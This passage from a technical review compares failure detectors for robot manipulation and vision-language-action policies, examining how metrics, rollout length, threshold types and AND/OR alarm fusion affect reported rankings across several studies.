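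$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{caught}}(1-t_i)+\text{TNR}\right).$$

For A, this is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.495. For B, it is (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.645, which is 0.15 higher.

The result depends on how steeply the credit for an alarm falls over the rollout. The formula gives no credit for an alarm at the end. If it gave half credit instead, A and B would tie at 0.70. Römer and colleagues note that the right balance depends on the job, since an early warning matters more in surgical assistance than in a warehouse.

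Timestep-wise accuracy also gives some very different detectors the same score. A detector gets 50% if it never raises an alarm, if it raises one at the first step of every rollout, or if it identifies every failure correctly but only at the last step.

The ranking on Pretzel, the rope-folding task, depended on the metric. PCA-kmeans raised an alarm almost immediately on every failure, but it also raised one on 70% of successes. It beat STAC on timestep-wise accuracy, 64% to 51%, but STAC had the higher balanced accuracy. ACE had the best timestep-wise accuracy, 75%, compared with 68% for a combined detector that waits for both ACE and RND-OE to cross their thresholds. The combined detector had the best balanced accuracy, 85%, compared with 82% for ACE. Classifying just one of the ten successful test rollouts differently would change balanced accuracy by more than those 3 points, so this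 lead is much weaker evidence than the difference in detection time, which was 0.13 for ACE and 0.33 for the combined detector.

### What to do with missed failures

If detection time is averaged only over caught failures, a detector can look fast by missing the difficult ones. Suppose detector A catches 20% of failures, all at time 0.1, and detector B catches 90%, all at time 0.4. Averaged over caught failures, A's detection time is 0.10 and B's is 0.40, so A ranks as faster. *SAFE* counts every missed failure as 1, which raises A's average to 0.82 and B's to 0.46 and puts B ahead.

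Timestep-wise accuracy is the average of the true negative rate and one minus the detection time as defined in *SAFE*, so it follows the *SAFE* rule that a missed failure adds nothing to the score.

The next table uses Römer and colleagues' five-task averages. The last column applies the *SAFE* rule to their published rates and alarm times, so its values are approximate.

| Score | Balanced accuracy | Timestep-wise accuracy | Detection time, caught failures | Detection time, missed failures as 1 |
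|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 74% | 63% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| LogpZO | 69% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| STAC | 68% | 57% | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| RND-OE | 67% | 59% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| RND-A | 62% | 56% | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| PCA-kmeans | 61% | 57% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

ACE ranks first on both accuracy measures. With timestep-wise accuracy, RND-OE moves ahead of STAC, and PCA-kmeans rises from last place to level with STAC. The rule for handling missed failures in detection time matters most for scores that miss many. Changing the rule increases ACE's lead over logpZO from 0.10 to 0.33, and RND-A goes from slightly faster than logpZO to slower.

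Xu and colleagues use another definition. They count steps from the start of the rollout and average over test rollouts, without limiting the average to failures. Taken literally, this includes false alarms, so a score that wrongly flags successful rollouts early would look faster. They report no value for a score that never raises an alarm.

Time limits also affect detection times expressed as fractions of the limit. An alarm at step 50 has a detection time of 0.5 if the limit is 100 steps and 0.25 if it is 200. On PushChair, logpZO's detection time of 0.26 corresponds to about step 6 of the 22 planning steps allowed. The average rollout lasts only 8 steps, so a typical rollout is nearly over when the alarm comes.

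### A score that only counts steps

Suppose a score increases by 0.1 at every step, whatever the robot does. Successful rollouts end after 60 steps, when the robot completes the task, and failed ones run to the 100-step limit. The successes finish with a score of 6 and the failures with a score of 10, so ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy are both 100%, even though the score measures only elapsed time.

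A timer can do well even on timestep-wise accuracy, which is meant to reward early prediction. With a threshold of 6, the alarm sounds at step 61 of every failure and never during a success, which gives (0.39 + 1)/2, or about 70%. ACE, the best single score in the table above, averages 63%, though the comparison is unfair to ACE because real successes vary in length.

Any score that adds up non-negative values over the rollout partly measures elapsed time. To measure this effect, Römer and colleagues compared running totals with sums over a sliding window, using a constant threshold for each. The running totals could increase accuracy, but they detected failures much later. They also did much better on tasks where failures lasted far longer than successes. The researchers conclude that running totals separate failed rollouts from successful ones mainly by their length.

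In a second comparison, which used step-by-step thresholds, scores computed from only the current step flagged most of the successful rollouts as failures and gave only slightly earlier warnings than scores computed over a window of steps. Longer windows generally improved accuracy but delayed the alarm, and the best length varied with the score and the type of threshold.

On short tasks, a window only partly limits the effect of rollout length on the score. Römer and colleagues used a window of 15 planning steps for both STAC and logpZO, almost twice the length of the average PushChair rollout. Most rollouts on that task therefore ended before the window was full, and both scores were effectively running totals. Both scores also got their best results on PushChair, 88% for STAC and 92% for logpZO. Rollout length may have helped, but we would need separate lengths for successful and failed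 rollouts to know how much.

A timer is less useful for detecting failures in the Sorting task because some failed rollouts were short. The researchers ended a rollout as soon as a block fell off the table and missed its box, because the policy could no longer recover.

### How SAFE removes the difference in length

On LIBERO-10, *SAFE* cuts every rollout to the length of the shortest one for its task before calculating ROC-AUC. A timer that scores rollouts only by elapsed time then gives successes and failures the same score, so its ROC-AUC for that task falls to 50%. The cut also prevents trained probes from gaining an advantage by recognising late steps, which only failed rollouts reach.

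The drawback is that the test leaves out everything after the fastest rollout finishes. If that happens at step 60 and the robot drops an object at step 70 of another rollout, the second rollout still counts as a failure, but the failure has to be predicted from the first 60 steps.

The correction also works only within a task. For example, a benchmark might have 50 rollouts of a short task, cut at 100 steps, with 10 failures, and 50 rollouts of a long task, cut at 200 steps, with 30 failures. The timer scores every long-task rollout higher than every short-task one. If we pool the two tasks and count ties as half, its ROC-AUC is 71%, because long-task rollouts fail more often. Averaging the two tasks' separate ROC-AUCs would bring it back to 50%.

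*SAFE* describes the cut as part of its ROC-AUC evaluation. Unless the researchers also applied the cut to their plots of balanced accuracy against detection time, a score that only tracks elapsed time would still do well in those plots on LIBERO-10.

### What counts as the first quarter?

Huang and colleagues report ActProbe's results after the first quarter of a rollout. This removes most of the advantage that longer failed rollouts give when the whole attempt is scored, but "a quarter" can mean two things. If it is a quarter of a 100-step time limit, a 60-step success and a 100-step failure are both scored on 25 steps. If it is a quarter of each rollout's length, the success is scored on 15 steps and the failure on 25.

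Scoring each rollout at a quarter of its own length would leave some of the length effect in place. The timer would still separate the two groups perfectly, with scores of 1.5 and 2.5. Even random noise would beat chance if the monitor kept the highest value so far, as ActProbe does. With 25 independent random values from the failure and 15 from the success, each of the 40 is equally likely to be the highest, so the failure would score higher with probability 25/40, giving a ROC-AUC of 62.5%.

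This bias would raise the results of every detector that keeps a maximum, so it wouldn't necessarily change which one ranks first. But it would raise results more for scores that fluctuate sharply than for smooth ones. Using the same number of steps for every rollout of a task removes the doubt about whether the bias affects the ranking.

### Early, whole-rollout and single-timestep ROC-AUC

Even when all rollouts have the same length, the three kinds of ROC-AUC measure different abilities. Suppose half of the rollouts fail, always at the midpoint. One score is high from the first step of every rollout that will fail, perhaps because the starting position is bad. Another score stays low until the failure and then jumps.

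| Score | First quarter | Whole rollout | Single timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Jumps at the failure | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The single-timestep measure treats the first half of a failed rollout as normal, so it penalizes a score that correctly predicts the failure from the start. Such a score is far more useful when the robot can still avoid the mistake, but a score that rises later is better for finding the moment of failure in a recording.

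The ranking can depend on how the methods are scored, so a change in ranking isn't necessarily a contradiction. In Ma and colleagues' tests with pi-0 on new tasks, ActProbe led SAFE-MLP by 2 points over whole rollouts but trailed it by 21 on single timesteps.

### Metrics that depend on the failure rate

Balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC give the same result whether failures are common or rare, as long as the scores of failures and of successes keep the same distributions. Several other metrics don't. To see how much this matters, take the average rates for ACE and logpZO in Römer and colleagues' tests and apply them to an imaginary policy that fails in 10% of its rollouts:

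| Metric | ACE | LogpZO |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 74% | 69% |
| Xu and colleagues' weighted accuracy | 88% | 58% |
| Plain accuracy | 60% | 81% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 19% | 28% |

The ranking changes with the metric even when the alarms are the same. ACE leads by 30 points on weighted accuracy because 90% of the weight goes to catching failures. On plain accuracy, logpZO leads by 21 points, since 90% of the rollouts are successes and ACE wrongly flags 44% of them.

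Precision-recall area is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall (the share of failures caught) across all thresholds. ROC-AUC's chance level is always 50%, but this metric's equals the share of rollouts that fail. On LIBERO-10 in *SAFE*, that share is 46% for OpenVLA and 15% for pi-0, so an area of 50% would be close to chance for OpenVLA and well above chance for pi-0. The metric suits someone who wants to know whether alarms are worth answering, but its values are hard to compare between policies.

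Hypervolume combines accuracy and speed without choosing a single threshold. At each threshold, a detector has three scores, such as the share of failures it catches, the share of successes it leaves alone and one minus its detection time. These are the sides of a box, and hypervolume is the volume that the boxes for all thresholds cover together. With only one threshold each, A from the first example would have a hypervolume of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08, and B would have 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.39.

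B's lead is much larger on volume than on timestep-wise accuracy because volume is the product of the three numbers. A detector that never raises an alarm scores zero, and so does one that always raises an alarm, which is more appropriate than a score of 50%. But an otherwise excellent detector that raises its alarms late also scores close to zero, and the volume still depends on the time limit and the rule for missed failures.

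### What a time-varying threshold did for STAC

A constant threshold works particularly poorly for a running total. Suppose a successful rollout adds 0.1 per step for 150 steps. The total ends at 15, so a constant threshold must be at least that high to avoid flagging this rollout. A failing rollout that starts the same way but adds 0.2 per step after step 50 doesn't reach 15 until step 100. With a time-varying threshold set 1 above the normal total at each step, the failing rollout would cross it just after step 60.

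In an additional experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with the time-varying band they had used for the other scores. In this table, the constant threshold comes before the slash and the band after it:

| Task | Average successful rollout, steps | Average alarm, step | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 151 | 352 / 119 | 38% / 76% |
| Square, camera bump | 195 | 373 / 118 | 63% / 64% |
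| Transport | 469 | 655 / 313 | 43% / 45% |
| Transport, camera bump | 484 | 638 / 241 | 72% / 46% |
| Toolhang | 480 | 662 / 295 | 26% / 37% |
| Toolhang, camera bump | 505 | 675 / 304 | 47% / 50% |
| Can | 116 | 384 / 306 | 31% / 22% |
| Can, camera bump | 116 | 386 / 208 | 26% / 5% |

The band made STAC faster in all eight settings. In six of them, the average alarm came before a typical successful run would have finished, which never happened with the constant threshold. The threshold therefore caused much of STAC's slowness in the main comparison.

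The effect on accuracy is less clear. Weighted accuracy rose in five settings and fell in three, and it averages 43% with either threshold because the large gain on Square offsets losses on Can and on Transport with the camera bump. On Can under normal conditions, catching failures accounts for 98% of weighted accuracy, so STAC must have caught about 30% of failures with the constant threshold and just over 20% with the band. Xu and colleagues report neither balanced accuracy nor false alarms for this experiment, so the results don't show where STAC would have ranked under equal conditions.

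A band doesn't necessarily remove the length effect either. While successful rollouts are still running, the timer's score matches theirs at every step, so it never crosses the band. Once they have all ended, there are no successful rollouts left to compare it with, and if the band stays at its last level, the timer soon crosses it.

### Three thresholds for the same detector

Römer and colleagues compared three types of threshold on their combined detector, with everything else about the scores unchanged:

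| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Detection time | Balanced accuracy | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 | 73% | 61% |
| Time-varying band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 | 78% | 62% |
| Set at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 | 78% | 65% |

The band and the step-by-step threshold have the same balanced accuracy, but one produces more than twice as many false alarms as the other. If a comparison used the band for one score and the step-by-step threshold for another, readers could easily mistake the gap in false alarms for a difference between the scores.

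In the appendix, the threshold at each step is the mean score of successful rollouts at that step plus a multiple of the standard deviation (1.64 for a 5% target). If the steps were independent and the scores normally distributed, a successful rollout with 30 planning steps would have a 79% chance of triggering at least one alarm. In practice, scores at neighbouring steps are similar, so the chance is lower.

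Both time-dependent thresholds compare a score with scores from earlier successful runs at the same step. This helps when the robot should have grasped an object by now and hasn't. But it can cause false alarms when a policy succeeds more slowly or does the parts of a task in a different order. The constant threshold raised fewer false alarms in those cases.

At least in this experiment, the ranking depends less on the target false-alarm rate than on the threshold type. Raising the target increased both correct and false alarms, and these effects largely cancelled out in balanced accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' real-robot tests, changing the target between 1% and 10% had little effect, because with so few calibration rollouts several targets lead to the same threshold.

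### STAC on the same rollouts

Römer and colleagues reused the PushT and PushChair rollouts that Agia and colleagues had published with STAC. On PushT, STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90% in the original tests and 71% in the new ones. Since the data came from the same source, a harder task or a worse policy is unlikely to explain the drop.

The calculation changed from a running total to a sum over the latest 15 planning steps, and Römer and colleagues averaged the results over several target false-alarm rates. At these settings, STAC missed half of the failures but raised few false alarms, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. The length of failed rollouts may also have helped the running total. The published results don't separate these causes.

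*SAFE* ran STAC with ten sampled chunks instead of 256. STAC-Single, which uses one sample, often did better than STAC with ten, even though more samples should give a better estimate of whether the policy has changed its plan. For pi-0 on the seen tasks of LIBERO-10, STAC scored 46.6% and STAC-Single 68.5%.

One possible cause is a bias in the standard formula for MMD, STAC's distance between two batches of plans. The formula compares every plan with every plan in its own batch, including itself, and a plan is always identical to itself. If both batches of $B$ plans come from the same distribution, the squared MMD is therefore above zero on average:

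$$\frac{2}{B}\,(1-\bar k),$$

where $\bar k$ is the average similarity of two independently sampled plans. Take the obstacle that a policy passes on the left or right with equal probability, so that $\bar k$ is 0.5. With 256 samples, the average is 0.004, which is negligible. With ten, it is 0.1. Over 30 planning steps, a running total would reach 3 without any change in the policy, while a real commitment to one side adds only 0.5.

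The bias is larger when the plans vary more, so ten-sample STAC partly measures spread instead of consistency. Some programs use a corrected formula that removes the bias, but scores from small batches still vary randomly.

Like sample size, MMD's similarity function may affect the ranking. *SAFE* used the same setting for every policy to control how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the usual form of this function, two plans 3 units apart already have a similarity of about 0.01, so moving them further apart barely changes the score, but the squared distance between two single plans keeps growing. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since squared error beat MMD on unseen tasks in every version of their detector.

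STAC's 46.6% was measured with ten samples, one similarity function and one policy, so it is not a reliable estimate for the 256-sample method or for action-output scores in general.

### How logpZO changed families

LogpZO has changed even more between studies, including what it takes as input:

| Study | Input | Data for fitting | How the score is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Encoded images and robot state | Human demonstrations | Current value |
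| Römer and colleagues | The policy's observation embeddings | Successful policy rollouts | Sum over 15 planning steps |
| *SAFE* | A VLA's internal embeddings | Successful and failed rollouts | Success score minus failure score |
| Huang and colleagues | Sequences of actions | Rollouts of the VLA | Action-output baseline |

The first two versions look similar but could rank unfamiliar observations differently. Römer and colleagues describe following the learned flow to its end, whereas Xu and colleagues describe a one-step shortcut in their appendix.

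The subtraction in *SAFE* uses failure data, which the original logpZO was designed to do without. The good results of this version on seen tasks, such as 92% for pi-0-FAST, therefore don't show how well a density estimate fitted only to successes works on a VLA.

Huang and colleagues' version of logpZO uses only actions, so ActProbe's 13-point lead over it for pi-0 on new tasks is not evidence about internal features. Averaging logpZO's results across these papers to judge embedding-based scores would mix in an action-output score.

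## Does combining the two families help?

Combining an embedding-based score with an action-output score can help, but it doesn't reliably beat using the better score alone. The result depends on the rule for combining the alarms, how sensitive each alarm is, and whether the two scores are wrong in the same cases.

### The arithmetic of two alarms

Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of failures and raise a false alarm on 10% of successes, and their alarms are independent among failures and among successes. An AND rule sounds the alarm only if both detectors do. It catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of failures and flags 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of successes. An OR rule sounds the alarm if either detector does, so it misses a failure only when both miss it. It catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of failures and flags 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of successes.

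Real detectors are unlikely to be independent, because they monitor the same robot. If each raises an alarm with probability $p$ and the correlation between their alarms is $\rho$, the probability that both do is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p) .$$

| Correlation | AND: failures caught / false alarms | OR: failures caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% / 1% | 96% / 19% |
| 0.5 | 72% / 5.5% | 88% / 14.5% |
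| 1 | 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% |

If the two detectors are perfectly correlated, the second adds nothing. But the correlation can differ between failures and successes. Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm (AND) works best when they catch the same failures and raise false alarms on different successes. Accepting an alarm from either one (OR) works best when they miss different failures and raise false alarms on the same successes.

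The choice between AND and OR also depends on sensitivity, with AND working better than OR when the individual detectors raise alarms readily. In the independent case above, balanced accuracy is 85% for one detector, 81.5% for AND and 88.5% for OR. If each detector instead caught 95% of failures with 30% false alarms, AND would reach 91% and OR only 74%.

The guarantees on false alarms don't require independence. Let $A$ and $B$ be the events that each detector raises an alarm during a new successful rollout, with probabilities of at most $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Both can happen only if each one happens, so

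$$P(A\cap B)\le \min(\alpha,\beta) .$$

For OR, adding the two probabilities counts the overlap twice, so

$$P(A\cup B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\cap B)\le \alpha+\beta .$$

Requiring both detectors to fire (AND) gives no more false alarms than the stricter detector alone, while raising an alarm when either fires (OR) can give a false-alarm rate as high as the sum of the two detectors' rates. To keep the OR rate within 5%, we could allow each detector 2.5%. With constant conformal thresholds, this requires at least 39 successful calibration rollouts instead of 19.

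The rules also affect timing. An OR alarm sounds as soon as the faster detector does, while an AND alarm sounds no earlier than the slower one. If the AND rule requires both scores to be high at the same step, the alarm may never sound, even though each detector has raised an alarm at some point.

### Requiring both alarms

In FIPER, Römer and colleagues flag a failure only when their novelty score, RND-OE, and their action score, ACE, both exceed their thresholds at the same step. They require both because a policy can handle some unfamiliar scenes, and its actions can vary during a success if the human demonstrations varied.

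FIPER's balanced accuracy averages 78%, compared with 74% for ACE, the best single score. The results by task are less consistent:

| Task | FIPER | ACE | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66% | 65% | 67% (logpZO) |
| Stacking | 73% | 73% | 75% (PCA-kmeans) |
| PushT | 71% | 71% | 71% (ACE and STAC) |
| Pretzel | 85% | 82% | 82% (ACE) |
| PushChair | 96% | 80% | 92% (logpZO) |

FIPER beats every score used alone only on the two real-robot tasks, which have 20 test rollouts each. Most of its average lead over ACE comes from PushChair, where its 16-point lead corresponds to roughly three or four rollouts. On the other four tasks, it leads ACE by an average of 1 point.

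On PushT, RND-OE alone raised an alarm almost immediately on most rollouts, including successful ones. Combining it with ACE under an AND rule therefore adds little, which may be why FIPER only matches ACE there.

FIPER also detects failures more slowly than either of its parts. Its average detection time is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for ACE and 0.18 for RND-OE. It still has the best timestep-wise accuracy, 65% to ACE's 63%, because it raises fewer false alarms.

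Römer and colleagues also tried an OR rule with the same two scores:

| Threshold | AND: caught / false alarms | AND: balanced accuracy | OR: caught / false alarms | OR: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% / 13% | 73% | 93% / 57% | 68% |
| Time-varying band | 72% / 16% | 78% | 98% / 82% | 58% |
| Set at each step | 91% / 35% | 78% | 100% / 95% | 53% |

The AND rule has higher balanced accuracy than the OR rule in every row, but the two never operate at similar false-alarm rates. OR alarms flag at least 57% of successful runs, and AND alarms flag at most 35%. A fair test would tighten the OR thresholds until both rules had the same false-alarm rate.

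For a rough comparison with OR, we can make AND more sensitive by adding random alarms to some of the rollouts it doesn't flag. With step-by-step thresholds and random alarms on 22% of those rollouts, AND would catch 93% of failures with about 49% false alarms, better than OR's 57% with a constant threshold. Catching 98% would require random alarms on 78% of those rollouts and raise false alarms to 86%, slightly worse than OR's 82% with the band. Neither rule clearly wins, and the table has no OR result near a 10% false-alarm rate, which an operator is more likely to want.

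Römer and colleagues argue that most failures involve both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions, because the AND rule still catches 91% of failures. At those thresholds, however, the rule also flags 35% of successes. With constant thresholds, AND catches 59% of failures and OR catches 93%. So in about a third of failures, at least one score exceeded its threshold, but both never did at the same time.

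The constant-threshold results are close to what two independent detectors would produce. If each caught 76% of failures with a 35% false-alarm rate, AND would catch 58% of failures with 12% false alarms, and OR would catch 94% with 58% false alarms. This is only a rough check, since it assumes the two detectors are equally sensitive and uses averages over five tasks. But it suggests the scores contain different information, and that the choice of thresholds largely determines which rule looks better.

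Römer and colleagues recommend OR with constant thresholds when a missed failure could hurt someone or damage expensive objects. They also tried a weighted sum of the two scores, which did no better and required choosing a weight for each task.

### Accepting either alarm

Seligmann and colleagues used an OR rule in VLA-FAIL to combine their plan-consistency score with their feature distance, so the system flags a failure when either score does. They found that the consistency score worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements. The feature distance tended to catch more failures when the robot kept retrying an action or fell back on default movements that didn't suit the scene. An AND rule would miss a failure that only one of the scores can detect.

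The monitor uses last-layer features to compute a Mahalanobis distance for each position in the action chunk, with a separate mean and covariance for each position, and takes the largest distance as the score. Using one mean and covariance for all positions gave worse results. On a kitchen task with X-VLA, the area under the precision-recall curve was 67% with shared statistics and 100% with separate ones.

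The features of a flow-matching VLA also depend on the random noise from which it generates an action. VLA-FAIL uses the same noise sample every time, so that a change in the distance reflects a change in the observation.

Each score has a constant conformal threshold with a 5% false-alarm target, so the bound is 10% when either score can raise an alarm. On the real-robot tasks, the researchers set the thresholds from only 20 successful runs. At a 5% target, the standard formula then sets each threshold at the highest peak score among those runs, so one unusual success can make a detector miss many failures.

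The real-robot tests cover six tasks and two VLAs, X-VLA and pi-0.5. The averages below exclude pi-0.5 on the cup-handling task because the paper lists identical results for both models on that task, which is probably a copying error.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan consistency | 67% | 7% | 80% |
| Feature distance | 51% | 5% | 73% |
| VLA-FAIL (either one) | 79% | 10% | 85% |
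| ACE | 63% | 7% | 78% |

Raising an alarm when either score signals a failure helps in VLA-FAIL, as expected for two detectors that rarely raise false alarms. VLA-FAIL catches 12 percentage points more failures than plan consistency alone and adds about 2 points of false alarms. For example, when pi-0.5 stacked T-shaped objects, the consistency score caught 35% of failures, the feature distance caught 53%, and the two together caught 66%, all without false alarms.

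But the consistency score might also catch more failures with a lower threshold. The researchers' main results address this by measuring precision-recall area, which covers all thresholds. To combine the scores, they rank the values of each one and use the more alarming rank. These are the averages for the six real tasks and for the four suites of LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with changed scenes and instructions:

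| Detector | X-VLA, real | Pi-0.5, real | X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | Pi-0.5, LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan consistency | 94.5% | 82.7% | 96% | 75% |
| Feature distance | 91.0% | 72.3% | 87% | 64% |
| VLA-FAIL | 94.2% | 76.8% | 94% | 72% |
| ACE | 91.2% | 67.0% | 82% | 73% |
| STAC | 47.7% | 77.7% | 100% | 45% |

Plan consistency alone does at least as well as the pair in all four columns. Among the 12 combinations of a real task and a VLA, VLA-FAIL beats both of its parts in only three, by 1 to 3 points.

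Seligmann and colleagues say that only the pair performs well on nearly all tasks. On the real tasks, however, plan consistency is never more than 7 points behind the feature distance. On pi-0.5's kitchen task, VLA-FAIL scores 74% and plan consistency scores 99%. The feature distance scores only 62% on that task, and its result varies greatly with the noise sample. A rule that takes the more alarming of two ranks also passes on the weaker detector's false alarms.

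Some of the sampling scores also beat VLA-FAIL. With pi-0.5, ACE beats it 95% to 74% on the kitchen task and 93% to 79% on a task with a mixer. STAC beats it 98% to 93% on X-VLA's cup handling, and on average in two columns of the table. But STAC's result is below 50% in the other two columns, and both ACE and STAC used 32 samples per step, which was too slow for real-time control. VLA-FAIL adds 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136 and 1 millisecond to pi-0.5's 77.

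With X-VLA, combining the two scores in VLA-FAIL catches failures slightly earlier than using either alone. The metric measures how early a detector catches failures across different levels of precision. It counts a missed failure as 1, and lower values are better. On LIBERO-Plus, VLA-FAIL gets 0.18, the feature distance 0.20 and plan consistency 0.27. With pi-0.5, VLA-FAIL gets 0.47, about the same as plan consistency at 0.46, and ACE is best at 0.43.

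The LIBERO-Plus results with conformal thresholds are hard to interpret. For X-VLA on the ten long tasks, the feature distance reportedly detects every failure, while VLA-FAIL detects 74%. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm whenever any of its component scores does, and the feature distance is one of them, so it can't miss a failure that the feature distance detects. The two results must therefore come from different runs or thresholds, or one of them is wrong.

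The embedding and action-output scores can both miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, since its features and plans may look normal. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model for these cases, as Sentinel does by pairing one with STAC.

### One model for both kinds of input

AND and OR rules ignore how far each score is from its threshold, but a learned model can use that information. Suppose a learned model raises an alarm when the contributions from the two scores add up to at least 1. If each contribution is 0.6, the total is 1.2 and the model raises an alarm. If each contribution were instead compared with a separate threshold of 0.8, neither AND nor OR would raise one.

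VLA-Scope, the monitor that Zhu and colleagues tested on OpenVLA in changed scenes, works this way. At each step, it puts 53 numbers into one logistic regression:

- 14 describe the robot's movements and gripper commands so far.
- 32 come from the VLA's internal features, averaged from step 10 to the current step and compressed with PCA.
- 7 encode the predicted type of scene change.

With $x$ as the standardised list of numbers, $w$ as the learned weights and $b$ as a constant, the failure probability is

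$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-b-w^\top x)} .$$

The researchers trained the regression on nine tasks at a time and tested it on the tenth. They also removed some of the inputs. These are the results after 60 actions, with an alarm whenever the predicted probability at that step is at least 50%:

| Inputs | ROC-AUC | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of change only | 67.4% | 58.6% | 24.8% |
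| Actions only | 77.6% | 63.3% | 14.0% |
| Actions and type | 79.1% | 63.2% | 14.7% |
| Internal features and type | 83.4% | 72.1% | 16.6% |
| All three | 85.0% | 70.7% | 12.5% |

The internal features contribute more than the actions. Adding actions to the internal features and predicted type raises ROC-AUC by only 1.5 points. It also lowers the false-alarm rate by 4 points, but the share of failures caught falls by just over 1 point. The action features take little compute, so even a small gain may be worthwhile. The researchers didn't test the internal features alone, or with actions but no predicted type, so the table can't show whether the full model needs the predicted type.

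VLA-Scope also beats the detectors that Zhu and colleagues retrained on the same rollouts. After 60 actions, ActProbe gets 81.3% and SAFE-MLP gets 80.6%. But VLA-Scope gets 83.4% even without action features, so fusion explains only part of its lead. After 30 actions, VLA-Scope leads ActProbe by only 76.8% to 76.0%.

The false-alarm rate of 12.5% counts only warnings that are active at step 60. By then, the probability had reached 50% at least once in 51% of the successful rollouts and 84% of the failed ones. A robot that stopped at the first warning would interrupt about half of the rollouts that would have succeeded. To interrupt fewer, it would need a higher threshold or a rule that waits for the warning to persist.

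VLA-Scope's first stage can also cause missed failures. In normal use, the regression runs only if a separate classifier labels the scene as changed, so the two stages form an AND rule. That classifier missed 216 of the 1,400 changed scenes, and 45 of those 216 rollouts failed. The results above leave out this step and score every rollout.

### The case for using actions alone

Huang and colleagues argue that a detector doesn't need to combine the two families. As evidence, they compare which of pi-0.5's failures on RoboCasa each detector caught. According to their diagram, ActProbe caught most of the failures that the embedding-based detectors SAFE-MLP and RND-OE caught, along with others that both missed. If so, adding either one to ActProbe with an OR rule would catch few extra failures.

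However, the diagram covers only failures, and a detector that always raised an alarm would catch all of them. The overlap is meaningful only if the detectors have similar false-alarm rates, which the paper doesn't report for this comparison. The diagram also can't show whether combining the detectors with AND would help, because that depends on whether they raise false alarms on the same successes.

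Huang and colleagues also reproduced FIPER on the same policy and benchmark. These are the ROC-AUC values for the first quarter of the rollout:

| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ACE from resampled chunks, no training | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| FIPER reproduction | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| ActProbe | 69.7% | 72.1% |

ActProbe leads by 2.7 points on seen tasks and 1.1 on unseen ones. The lead on unseen tasks is too small to settle the question, because ActProbe's own result is 1.7 points higher, at 73.8%, in the paper's main comparison. ActProbe also trains on failure labels, which the original FIPER doesn't need.

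The FIPER reproduction does 8 to 10 points better than ACE alone, but this may not show that fusion helps. The paper's appendix describes the reproduction as an "action-resampling baseline", so it may have left out FIPER's embedding score. The gain could also come from summing ACE over a window of steps. The paper doesn't explain how it turned FIPER's two thresholds into the single score that ROC-AUC requires.

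### Choosing a rule

The choice between AND and OR depends partly on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. With the two independent detectors from the start of this section and a policy that fails in 10 of 100 rollouts, OR catches 1.6 more failures than one detector but raises 8.1 more false alarms, while AND misses 1.6 more failures but raises 8.1 fewer false alarms. OR is therefore better if a missed failure is worse than about five false alarms; otherwise AND is better.

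Requiring both scores to raise an alarm (AND) is justified when each catches most failures but they raise too many false alarms for different reasons, and when the delay from waiting for the slower score is acceptable. FIPER's lower false-alarm rate is the best evidence for this, though its gain in accuracy over ACE comes mostly from one small test. AND is a poor choice when one score can't detect an important type of failure, because the other score's correct alarms are then blocked.

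Raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold (OR) makes sense when each score raises few false alarms and the two catch different failures. VLA-FAIL's results with fixed thresholds support this. Before adding the second score, an operator should check whether lowering the first score's threshold would catch as many failures at the same total false-alarm rate.

Learned fusion needs labelled failures from tasks and conditions like those the robot will meet. With such data, VLA-Scope's simple regression is a reasonable starting point, but it should include only inputs that improve results on held-out tasks. Without failure data, combining the two scores with AND or OR is easier to justify, because successful rollouts are enough to set both thresholds.
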